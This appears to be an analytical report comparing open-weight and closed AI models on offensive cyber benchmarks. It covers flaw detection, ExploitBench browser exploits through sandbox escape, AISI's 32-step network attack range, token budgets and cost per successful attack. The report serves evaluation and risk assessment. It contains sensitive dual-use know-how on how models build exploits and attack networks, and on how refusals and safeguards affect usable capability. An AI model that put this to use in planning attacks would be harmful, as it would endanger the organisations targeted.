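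By September 2026 Anthropic thought the gap had narrowed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote, about five months after the Mythos announcement, that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" in open form. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the paper also cites an assessment that month by CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On Anthropic's account, open models had not matched Mythos in April, when Fort ran his test. This is compatible with Fort's view if small models could recognise the showcased flaws in April but could not have found them unaided, or built the attacks that Mythos built from them.

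### False alarms

Errors like those on FreeBSD's repaired function matter much more in a search than in a test on one function, because a search covers so much sound code. Suppose one function in every 1,000 has a real flaw, and a detector catches 90% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. In 1,000 functions, it would find 0.9 real flaws on average and wrongly flag about 50 sound functions, so someone would have to read through roughly 55 false alarms for each real find.

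A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even one that caught every flaw would raise 50 false alarms for each real flaw. Cutting the share of sound functions that the original detector flags from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the number to between five and six. When searching a whole codebase, recognising safe code therefore matters more than finding slightly more flaws, and the models in Fort's follow-up test were much worse at recognising safe code. Their 67% error rate on the repaired function can't be used directly in this calculation, though. A function that contained a flaw until its last repair looks more suspicious than most code, and the wording of the prompt probably encouraged the models to report something.

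Pesoli and colleagues express the same problem as the cost of each confirmed flaw, which is the total cost of generating and checking the reports divided by the number that turn out to be real. If each report takes an hour to check, the detector above takes about 57 hours of expert time per real flaw, however cheap the model is. A small model lowers the cost of generating reports, but it can make each confirmed flaw more expensive if it also raises more false alarms.

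A second stage that threw out 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real finds would reduce the checking, leaving about three false alarms for each real flaw. Actual second stages seem to be weaker than this. PentesterLab (2026) describes an AI bug hunter whose raw findings were about 80% false, and a separate agent assigned to disprove them reduced that share to only about 60%. Running the program is a better check where possible, because an input that reliably crashes the software is strong evidence of a real flaw. That works for memory errors, the kind that CyberGym covers, but not for flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a web page that shows one customer another customer's records.

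False alarms are also a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A company has to sort through every report to fix all the serious flaws in its software, while an attacker can try the most promising reports and stop at the first one that works.

### Fifteen flaws in a web app

Web applications have many flaws that don't cause crashes. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (2026), Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models on Fider, an open-source application for collecting user feedback. They work for Hacktron, which sells automated security testing, and they ran the models inside the company's own software. Each model had to rediscover 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had already repaired. The models could not have remembered the repairs, which were published after their training data ended, or looked them up, because they had no internet access.

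| Model | Access | Flaws found, of 15 | Critical and high-severity flaws found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | closed | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | open | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 | open | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | open | 3 | 2 |

The closed models found 9.25 flaws on average, and the open models found 6. The best open model, DeepSeek V4, matched two closed models on the serious flaws. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found a critical flaw that depended on a subtle feature of the Go programming language and would have let an attacker take over accounts without logging in. Pedhapati and colleagues estimate that open models are three to six months behind the frontier.

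That estimate rests on little evidence. If each flaw were an independent trial, chance alone would typically move a mid-table score by about two flaws either way, enough to reorder most of the table. Fider is also a small application, as Pedhapati and colleagues acknowledge, so the models had less code to search than in most CyberGym projects.

The test also measures only recall, the share of known flaws that a model finds, and not precision, the share of its reports that are real. MiniMax M3 could have filed a hundred false reports, or none, and received the same score. An earlier Hacktron comparison on the same application did count false reports. Hacktron's full system had 4 false reports out of 31, while its competitors Aikido and XBOW had 2 out of 19 and 1 out of 25, respectively. A Hacktron employee judged the company's own reports, and an outside firm, Doyensec, supplied the competitors'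 figures. These rates are for complete products with a checking stage, so they don't show how often each model would report false flaws on its own.

Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested whether models could find places in real open-source applications where a user could reach someone else's data by changing an identifier. It scored them with F1, which does penalise false alarms because it is high only when recall and precision are both high. The detector in the worked example, with 90% recall and under 2% precision, would have an F1 score of about 3.5%. According to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own product scored 53% to 61%. According to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home*, the product runs frontier models in software that lists the places to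 check and sends the model to each one, which is the narrowing that Fort had in mind. GLM-5.2's two-point lead over the better Claude setup is too small to mean much, and none of the models was good at the task without such software.

Different models also tend to find different flaws. On CyberGym in 2025, the best model solved 17.9% of the tasks, and all the models together solved 27.2%. The security consultancy SRLabs ran four models over two codebases and counted 53 categories of reported vulnerability, only two of which appeared in all four models' reports. SRLabs did not confirm that every category was a real flaw. However, a Gemma 4 model with about 3.8 billion active parameters found three real flaws that much larger frontier models had missed, which SRLabs attributes to its prompts. A small model can therefore find flaws that a stronger one has missed, even if it would do badly alone.

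### Refusals and usable capability

Opus 4.8 scored below Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper Anthropic model. Pedhapati and colleagues were not sure why, but suspected that Opus 4.8's safeguards had interfered or that it had reasoned itself out of real findings. If the safeguards were responsible, its score partly reflected Anthropic's restrictions on the model.

In a separate evaluation, the safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, though it had no completed run of the hacking benchmark for Opus 4.7.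 Other evaluators reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. Irregular placed its hacking ability in the same range as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, with lower reliability, and CAISI put its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

Evaluators have no neutral way to score refusals. Counting refusals as failures would give Opus 4.7 a score near zero, which badly understates its capability. Excluding the refused tasks would leave only those that looked harmless enough to attempt, and these may well be easier.

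A model's capability is what it can do with its safeguards off, while its usable capability is what a particular person can get it to do. Suppose a closed model can solve 80% of a set of tasks but refuses half of them regardless of difficulty, so an ordinary customer gets 40%. An open model that can solve 50% and refuses nothing is more useful to that customer. It lags in capability but leads in usable capability, where its lag in months is negative. Because CAISI and AISI test closed models with safeguards off, an attacker may be better off with an open model before the lag they report has passed.

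Usable capability also depends on who the user is. Project Glasswing partners can use nearly all of Mythos Preview's ability, while the public cannot use the model at all. Defenders without special access face the same refusals as attackers. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a team whose request for a security scan of its own software triggered Fable 5's safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

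Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues from that experience that open models favour defence, because a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, pointing out that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week but a hospital cannot. Their disagreement is mostly about how fast defenders can act on what the models find. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking reports, reviewing repairs and releasing them. Once an equally capable open model comes out, attackers can also find any flaws that remain unrepaired.

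## Building a working browser exploit

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI reported how well leading models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working exploits. The best US models achieved arbitrary code execution on about half of the flaws. Kimi K3, which had just overtaken GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-weight model in their tests, achieved it on none. This is some evidence against the view that open models quickly learn to do short hacking tasks, because each task involved one flaw and no network.

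### How ExploitBench grades an exploit

The institutes used ExploitBench, the test by Lee and Brumley that divides exploit development into 16 milestones. Its 41 flaws are all in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Edge and other browsers. Google has spent years hardening V8 and offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, even if it has already fixed the flaw. One of V8's defences, the V8 sandbox, confines a web page's data to its own region of memory, so an attacker who corrupts that region still has to escape it.

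For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, a short description and the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time or money because providers' speeds and prices differ so much.

Software checks each milestone without an AI judge. It rearranges the program's memory between runs, so a submission with a copied memory address fails. In the main set of runs, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit for them. The rearrangement stops a model from replaying a published exploit unchanged, but the model can still use general methods it has read about.

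The table shows, for each of five models, the number of flaws (out of 41) on which it reached at least one milestone at each stage in Lee and Brumley's May 2026 tests. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 are open-weight. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and the table uses its best results.

| Stage | Milestones | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 41 |
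| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 | 16 |
| Gain some control inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Get past the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirect the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every model reached the faulty code, which means little because the patch shows where it is. In May, the large differences at later stages were mostly between Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, and every other model. Publicly available closed models usually got one stage further than open models, but were still almost as far from code execution. GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

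The top milestone also amounts to taking over only one browser tab, not the whole computer, according to Anthropic's account of the test, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). ExploitBench doesn't check whether an exploit would evade security software or work on an unknown version of V8. In an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Brumley himself warned against applying the results to other software. Chrome is an unusually well-audited target, and a web application might give quite different results.

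### The July assessment

The score on ExploitBench is the share of all milestones that a model reaches. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A model that caused a crash by triggering every flaw, but got no further, would reach 5 of the 16 milestones and score 31%, about the same as Kimi K3. Since Kimi K3's score is an average, the model probably got further than that on some flaws and never triggered others.

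In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, the most capable US models achieved code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. At the usual 95% confidence level, Kimi K3's true success rate on flaws like these could still be as high as about 7%, because with that rate it would fail all 41 tasks about 5% of the time. With a true rate of 2%, it would fail them all 44% of the time.

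Even a 2% rate would matter, because an attacker who tried 50 different flaws would have a 64% chance of getting at least one working exploit. But the result rules out a rate near the leaders' 49%.

The two institutes called the assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests on it, and its place on CAISI's overall cyber scale depends on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 also trailed the US leaders in the institutes' test on "The Last Ones", a 32-step network attack. Its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, so refusals cannot explain its low score.

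Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had reported four models' scores on ExploitBench and on a set of difficult CTF challenges.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (difficult challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

These figures suggest, roughly, that whether open models trail further in exploit development than on puzzles depends on which closed model they are compared with. GLM-5.2 scored 60% as much as Mythos Preview on the CTF challenges but only 37% as much on ExploitBench. Against Opus 4.8, the shares were 81% and 56%. Against GPT-5.5, however, they were nearly equal, at 56% and 53%. The results vary because closed models also have different strengths. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the CTF challenges but scored well below it on ExploitBench.

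GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint assessment. The difference may come from how the evaluators combined repeated attempts. *exploitbench eval*, a published version of the grading code, produces both an average over attempts and a count of every milestone reached in any attempt. The count is always at least as high as the average. The code also awards all 16 points to any attempt that achieves code execution, even if it skipped some milestones, which slightly favours the strongest models.

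Setups differ by more than that between organisations. The public leaderboard gave GPT-5.5 an average of 5.51 milestones, or 34%, while CAISI measured 41%. It gave Mythos Preview 62%, while CAISI measured 57%. A difference of a few points between models tested separately is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the US leaders is far too large to come from differences in setup.

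### From no successes to near parity with Mythos Preview

A large gap in scores may not last long. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but an open-weight model seems to have come close in about three months.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic then tested it on the ExploitBench flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. On another of Anthropic's exploit tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had solved.

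Anthropic's 14% success rate for Mythos Preview is surprisingly low. Lee and Brumley reported that the model achieved code execution on 18 flaws, with a median of two successes in three attempts on those flaws, which implies that it succeeded in more than a fifth of all attempts. Anthropic must have used different conditions or counted success more strictly, and it isn't clear that GLM-5.3 would have come as close to Mythos Preview under Lee and Brumley's conditions. Anthropic also argues that GLM-5.3 is dangerous, so a small gap between the models helps its argument.

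Z.ai's own results support the same conclusion. *GLM-5.3*, the company's page describing the model, reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The two scores are only roughly comparable because Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in a different harness and counted every milestone reached in any of three attempts. Z.ai's scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are identical to those in the joint assessment, so it probably copied them rather than running its own tests.

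On the larger ExploitGym test, GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues test whether models can turn known flaws in many programs into working exploits. By default, the test switches off defences such as the V8 sandbox. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks (17%) in two hours. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 (12%), with a time limit adjusted for the model's speed.

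If the ExploitBench match holds, open models lagged the frontier by a little under five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. That is close to the four months AISI measured on narrow tasks. Kimi K3 had scored zero at the top of the ladder in July, but that gap reflected the size of the frontier's jump rather than the time open models take to catch up.

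Closed models had improved in the meantime. In Z.ai's table, Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 78.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.5%, both more than 20 points above GLM-5.3.

A small test by the security company Hacktron suggests that the remaining gap matters outside benchmarks. The October 2026 test, described in *php2shell*, used a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites. Hacktron gave five models an exploit that worked on one server, and they had to adapt it to a server with a different setup.

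| Model | Access | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | closed | succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | failed | over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | failed | over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | failed | over 18 h | $120 |

GLM-5.3 got its exploit to work on its own copy of the software but never on the target. The other two open models did not complete the first step. Hacktron reports only one run per model on one flaw, and another run might have ended differently. Still, the open models had at least three times as long as the closed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro spent more than Mythos 5.1.

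Models can also build exploits with a little human help. According to Kumari, Anthropic used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, to combine two publicly known flaws into a Chrome exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. This wasn't autonomous hacking, but an attacker could easily spare 20 minutes.

### Why the open models stopped short

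Several explanations are in circulation for the July gap. They are not exclusive, and the evidence behind them is very uneven.

Building a browser exploit takes many dependent steps, and a model that loses track of them will fail, as it would when attacking a network. When Mythos Preview achieved code execution, it typically did so between turns 110 and 200.

But Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models got stuck before the 300-turn limit, with widely varying numbers of turns left. They concluded that the models were limited by their reasoning rather than their turn budget. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model that has lost its plan might also stop early.

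A second set of runs addresses that objection by having the harness prompt models to keep going and to submit partial work. With prompting, Kimi K2.6 gained some control inside the sandbox on 3 flaws, up from 0, while GLM-5.1 stayed at 3. Neither model got past the sandbox, so stopping early was evidently not their main problem.

The pattern of failures also looks more like the model lacked a skill needed to escape the sandbox than like steady attrition over a long task. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws and gained some control inside the sandbox on 12 of them, but escaped on none. If its chance of escaping had also been 50% each time, it would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of failing on all 12. When the harness prompted it to keep going, it escaped on only one flaw.

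Extra time helps somewhat. On ExploitGym, Z.ai found that Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks in two hours and 70 in six, while GLM-5.3 went from 105 to 130. Some of Kimi K3's failures there were attempts it had not finished. Task length is therefore part of the explanation, but the evidence for a specific missing ability is stronger.

**Specialist training.** The best evidence that training is responsible comes from GLM-5.3. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Two months after GLM-5.2 came out, GLM-5.3 raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. So GLM-5.2 was not weak because its base model was too small or lacked knowledge.

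Reports differ on what the new training contained. Axios reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated security model, and that the ability appeared as the company trained it on longer and more varied software work. Axios's account implies that the model needed practice at hacking, while KrASIA's implies that it may mostly have needed practice at long tasks, in which case the length of the chain would matter after all. Both kinds of training could have contributed.

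OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes something closer to a controlled comparison. GPT-5.6-Cyber is GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training on tasks such as exploit development. The extra training improved its results on ExploitGym. On ExploitBench, which OpenAI considers harder, GPT-5.6 Sol did best within the standard 300 turns and used fewer tokens. The gap between the two models narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

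Specialist training therefore does not automatically produce better browser exploits. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already very good at them, and OpenAI had described it as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. Specialist training may help a model that starts at 24% much more.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at building exploits comes from distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable into Kimi K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive hacking requests, so a training set of Claude's answers would contain few exploits. A model trained on it could match Claude at general work and still be poor at building attacks.

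This explanation is conjecture based on an accusation that The Decoder reports without confirming, and it fits some of the evidence badly. Kimi K3 scored 80.0% on CyberGym in Z.ai's table, only four points below Fable 5. Anthropic's filters have blocked even a request to scan one's own software for flaws, so a lack of Claude's security answers should have lowered that score too. CyberGym may reward memory of published fixes, though, which would weaken this objection. Filters also can't explain why Anthropic's own Opus 4.7 escaped the sandbox on no flaws in the main runs in May and on only one with prompting. If distillation played a part, it probably added to a difficulty that most models shared.

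**Weak elicitation.** Evaluators may have failed to get the best out of the open models. CAISI tried to avoid this with GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, matching its harness closely to the official one, and keeping the prompts that push a model to continue. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing was wrong with its copy. The joint assessment had less freedom with Kimi K3, so that model's score could be a few points too low.

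Better harnesses change results. GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 20 flaws in Codex, compared with 13 in the standard harness, at about a fifth of the cost. Prompting can also lower results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count at the same stage fell from 16 to 8, partly because its connection failed more often. In Lee and Brumley's tests, though, the most any harness added was code execution on one more flaw. Even if Kimi K3's true rate were at the 7% ceiling and better elicitation doubled it, the model would succeed on 14% of the flaws, compared with 49% for the US leaders.

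## Short tasks against a 32-step network attack

Puzzles, flaw searches and browser exploits differ in many ways besides length, so comparing a model's lag across them shows little about the effect of length. A better test is for one evaluator to give the same open models both short tasks and a long attack, as AISI did in a study published on 17 July 2026, six days before the joint assessment of Kimi K3. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model at its release.

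### The 70 short tasks

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its 70 narrow tasks, under the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens, and averaged the success rates. The tasks cover skills such as vulnerability research, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography.

GLM-5.2's four-month lag comes from these tasks, on which it did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older. CAISI, using its own tests, also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6's.

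GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. If Z.ai had only tuned its model for familiar puzzles, it would probably have matched Opus 4.6 on the easy tasks and fallen behind on the expert ones. AISI also keeps its tasks private, which makes tuning for them difficult. The expert level has only eight tasks, though, so a single task that one model always solves and the other never solves would shift the gap between their scores by 12.5 percentage points. The test could easily miss a moderate gap between the models on the hardest tasks.

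In 2025 AISI found open models 6 to 10 months behind, so the gap on short tasks seems to have narrowed. Those earlier tests were internal, so outsiders cannot check how much of the change comes from the models rather than from how AISI tested them. In the 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, usually in reverse engineering, but AISI reports that safeguards hardly affected the results.

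### The long attack

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network with four subnets (separate sections of the network) and about 20 machines. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, 40 times the limit on a narrow task.

The 32 steps are checkpoints along a mostly fixed route. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the attacker first scouts the network and breaks into web applications. The attacker then steals passwords, spreads between machines and does reverse engineering, before tampering with the company's software build system and taking data out of the network. Later checkpoints require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

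In AISI's paper on its ranges, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need. The last ten steps would therefore take the expert about 8 hours, roughly three times as long per step as the first 22. A model that averages 11 steps, about a third of the total, has therefore done much less than a third of the work.

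(AISI's later posts put the whole range at 20 expert hours instead of 14. At 14 hours it would be only slightly longer than the longest narrow task.)

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It stalled there and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

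DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, finishing below Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that came out seven months earlier and was not among the best at hacking even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag behind the frontier on the long attack must therefore be more than seven months, which is longer than the four to seven months AISI gives for both open models in its summary of the study.

Both open models fell further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks, as the claim predicts. For GLM-5.2 the difference is about three months, the time between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. That is one generation of a single company's models, and the estimate is based on ten runs, though AISI reports broadly consistent results on its other ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro's drop is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

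### Kimi K3 finishes once

Kimi K3 did much better than either model. In the July assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten runs. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times in ten.

| Model | Access | Average steps, of 32 | Runs that finished, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models, July 2026 | closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the best |
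| Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | closed | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 17 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | closed | 16 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 11 | none reported |

Kimi K3's average includes the run that reached step 32, so the other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps. Its typical attempt therefore got about as far as that of Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier.

Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten runs, which gives only a very imprecise estimate of its true success rate. A standard method for small samples puts the 95% interval at about 2% to 40%. If the true rate is 2%, AISI was lucky to see a success, since fewer than one in five sets of ten runs would include one. If it is 40%, Kimi K3 is fairly dependable at attacking networks like this one.

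The interval is wide enough that Kimi K3 may be no worse than the April version of Mythos Preview, which finished three times. If the two models had the same true completion rate, their four finishes would split at least as unevenly as 3 to 1 more than half the time. The difference from a model that finished seven runs is much clearer, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

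For the same reason, the date a model first finishes the attack is a poor measure of lag. By that measure, Kimi K3 lags Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, by a little over three months, the time between their releases. But a first finish depends partly on how many runs the evaluator does. A model with a true completion rate of 3% has a 26% chance of finishing at least once in 10 runs and a 95% chance in 100.

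The date of the first reliable finish is more informative. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3. When the institutes last updated the Kimi K3 assessment, on 12 August, they reported no open model that came near 6 in 10. By then the lag for reliable attacks was about three months and still growing. The assessment does not show when it ended.

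How much reliability matters depends on the attacker. An attacker whose model succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. On an undefended range, a failed run wastes only tokens. In a monitored network, a failed first attempt may alert the defenders and make a second attempt less likely to work. An attacker who does not care which company they breach can avoid this by trying each target once.

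AISI also planted the route through "The Last Ones". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a later range with stronger security controls and no planted route.

### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular's tests give similar results on different scenarios. Its CyScenarioBench suite contains multi-stage attacks in which the model has to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from failures. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve any. GLM-5.2 often completed the scouting or an early break-in but never finished a scenario.

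GLM-5.3 then completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once each, Pogorelec reports. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, non-identical assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular counts a scenario as complete if GLM-5.3 succeeded even once, so its figure, like a first finish on "The Last Ones", measures the hardest thing the model can do but not how often it succeeds. A model could score 3 of 13 while failing nearly every attempt.

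Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, that long attacks will stay out of reach of open models for years. Two evaluators with separate private tests saw open models finish their first attack within a few months of the closed models.

### More tokens, more steps

In its paper on ranges, AISI found that the number of tokens a model may process affects its progress about as much as a new generation of models does. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on "The Last Ones" and on a seven-step industrial range. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones" rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens gave gains of up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

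None of the seven models completed the industrial range. The most recent ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past the third.

Progress grew with the logarithm of the tokens used, as it did on the narrow tasks. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens to 16 at 100 million, or nearly two more steps per doubling. An early doubling takes only a few million tokens but the last takes 50 million, so later steps require more tokens.

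If the same line continued, Opus 4.6 would need almost 400 times the 100-million-token budget to average all 32 steps, which would cost about $32,000 per run at the price AISI quotes. The true cost would probably be higher because the later steps take longer. Newer closed models averaged 28.5 steps within 100 million tokens. Spending more takes no technical skill and gains an attacker a few more steps, but it is a very expensive substitute for a better model.

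### What a capped budget hides

A limit on tokens affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task increased with the time the task takes a skilled person, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. If every task has the same limit, one that allows a full attempt at short tasks may stop a model before it could have finished a long one.

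No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen even the newest closed models fail to finish, and might have concluded that no model could carry out the attack.

A token cap can also make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 progressed together up to step 11, which Opus 4.6 would reach after about 16 million tokens at the rate above. If AISI had stopped the runs there, it would have judged the two models equal and put GLM-5.2 four months behind, as on the narrow tasks. At 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind.

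A limit above 100 million tokens would probably have widened the gap further, because GLM-5.2 had stalled while the newest closed models were still making progress. AISI finds that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For frontier models, raising the limit on narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task they complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher limit did not change which closed models the open ones matched on the narrow tasks, but the range result shows that a larger budget can do so on longer tasks.

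AISI proposes testing each model at several token budgets and checking whether its results have stopped improving. If a model is still improving at the largest budget, its score is only a lower bound on its ability. If progress has flattened, as GLM-5.2's had, more tokens are unlikely to help, and the model must be failing for some other reason.

### What the runs cost

The open models were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. AISI's figures, in US dollars, are as follows.

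| Model | One 100-million-token range run | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI calculated these costs from the prices each developer advertises for its own service. It ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. An attacker who ran an open model privately would pay for hardware instead, and the table gives no estimate of that cost.

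The prices for narrow tasks cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. These tasks are probably easier than average, and the prices do not show what a cheap model costs on tasks it usually fails. The prices are also higher than those for the range would suggest. At $0.85 per million tokens, a full attempt of 2.5 million tokens by Opus 4.6 would cost about $2, not $15. AISI may have taken the figures from attempts with a higher token limit, or the range runs may contain more repeated text, which providers usually charge less for.

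Cost per success, a measure from Irregular that AISI also recommends, is a better way to compare attackers' costs. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a closed model costs $85 a run and finishes "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 runs, each finished attack costs about $121. To match that, GLM-5.2, at $46 a run, would have to finish 38% of its runs, but they stalled around step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro would need to finish only 1%.

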